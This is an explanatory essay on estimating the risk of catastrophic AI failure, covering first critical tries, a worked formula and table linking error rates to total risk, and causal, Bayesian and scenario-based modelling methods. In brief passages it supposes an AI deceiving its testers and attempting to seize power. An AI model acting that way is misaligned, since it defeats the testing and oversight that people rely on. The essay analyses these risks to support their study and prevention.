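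Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the Moon landing as an example of a complex project that succeeded the first time. People usually manage this by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the real ones. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The first atomic bomb also worked in its first full test. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that engineers do not need to build the same bridge 100 times before they can rely on it. But they do have an accurate theory of bridges and many similar bridges to learn from.

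These examples show that a first try can succeed, but not how often. In the launch record, about 28% of the first few launches of new rockets failed. An AI system that might deceive its testers could be harder to test in advance than a rocket. But having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that each side in a war may have only one chance, yet one side can still win. An AI would also be on its first try at seizing power, and it might fail.

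Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a critical try, which he defines as the first point at which AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. People might prevent any single system from gaining that ability by distributing power widely and strengthening defences. It would be harder to prevent several systems from gaining it collectively, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others.

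If developers do face a critical try, the relevant rate is how often they make errors at first, before anyone outside the team corrects them. In the wartime bomb programmes, that rate was twice the rate of errors that persisted.

### From an error rate to a risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that much of the danger could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI developers make 20 major decisions and get 10% of them seriously wrong. We would expect two errors, and if the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is 88%, so much depends on what happens after an error.

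Let *e* be the error rate, *u* the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and *c* the share of uncaught errors that cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − *e* × *u* × *c*)²⁰.

If 10% of errors go uncaught and 1% of those are catastrophic, each decision carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the total risk is about 0.2%. If 50% go uncaught and 20% of those are catastrophic, the risk per decision is 1% and the total risk is about 18%.

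| Error rate | 10% uncaught, 1% of those catastrophic | 25% uncaught, 5% of those catastrophic | 50% uncaught, 20% of those catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 33% |

Raising the error rate from 5% to 20% increases the total risk at most about fourfold. Moving from the first set of assumptions to the last multiplies it by roughly 80 to 100. Most of the disagreement about AI is over those assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that people would catch most errors and contain the rest, while Yudkowsky expects an error with superintelligence to be hard to correct and fatal.

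The historical record contains a little evidence about how many errors go uncaught. Two of the four mistakes in the bomb programmes persisted, but four cases are too few to rely on. There is almost no evidence about what share of errors would cause a global catastrophe, because no technological error has ever caused one.

Compton's limit of three in a million is strict. By the same formula, with a 10% error rate, *u* × *c* would have to be below about 1.5 in a million to keep the total risk under that limit. Even if only one error in 1,000 went uncaught, no more than 0.15% of the uncaught errors could be catastrophic.

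The calculation also assumes the decisions are independent. If all 20 decisions relied on the same assumption, with a 10% chance of being wrong, the highest figure in the middle row would fall from 18% to about 9%. In the lowest case, the total would hardly change.

### Combining history with causal models and expert judgement

Researchers are trying to replace invented inputs like these with estimates that other people can check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It proposes combining records of past incidents, tests of AI systems and structured expert judgement in a causal model that sets out the steps from an AI capability to harm. It focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control.

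One method, which Malcolm Murray and others proposed in 2025, begins with a specific scenario, such as criminals attacking company networks. Modellers use historical data to estimate the damage without AI, and experts use benchmark results to judge how much AI would change each step. For example, if there are 100 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $120 million. The actual method uses a range for each input and runs many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

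Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on its causes. Modellers can update the probabilities as new evidence arrives. A historical error rate could serve as one of the starting values. Suppose 10% of comparable safety decisions were wrong, and staff had missed warning signs before 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. If a reviewer finds that an AI company missed such signs, the chance that its decision was wrong rises from 10% to

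(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

Experts would still have to judge whether missed warnings mean the same thing at an AI company as they did at a space agency.

Modellers can also leave out dangers that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Writing out every step of a disaster can also reduce exaggerated fears, because it may show how many unlikely things would have to happen.

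Jackson and colleagues identify several problems that neither kind of model has solved. Most models assume that their inputs are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. They cover only some possible scenarios, so many may underestimate the total risk.

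Good evidence is also scarce. Incident records rarely show how much AI contributed to an attack, and as more attackers use AI, attacks without it will become harder to find for comparison. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular because it uses AI to estimate the danger of AI.

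The most basic difficulty is validating the models, which means checking their predictions against what happens. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, and the models exist to help prevent one. For now, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a model, varying its inputs to see which ones matter, and comparing models built on different assumptions. Two models with different estimates of the expected damage may still predict that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That could help a company choose a safeguard, but it would not show whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

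Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies let risk estimates inform but not determine their decisions. They thought the estimates were still highly unreliable, and warned that a fixed limit on risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low numbers. The shuttle programme may be a precedent, since NASA chose to assume a far lower rate of booster failure than its own study had found.
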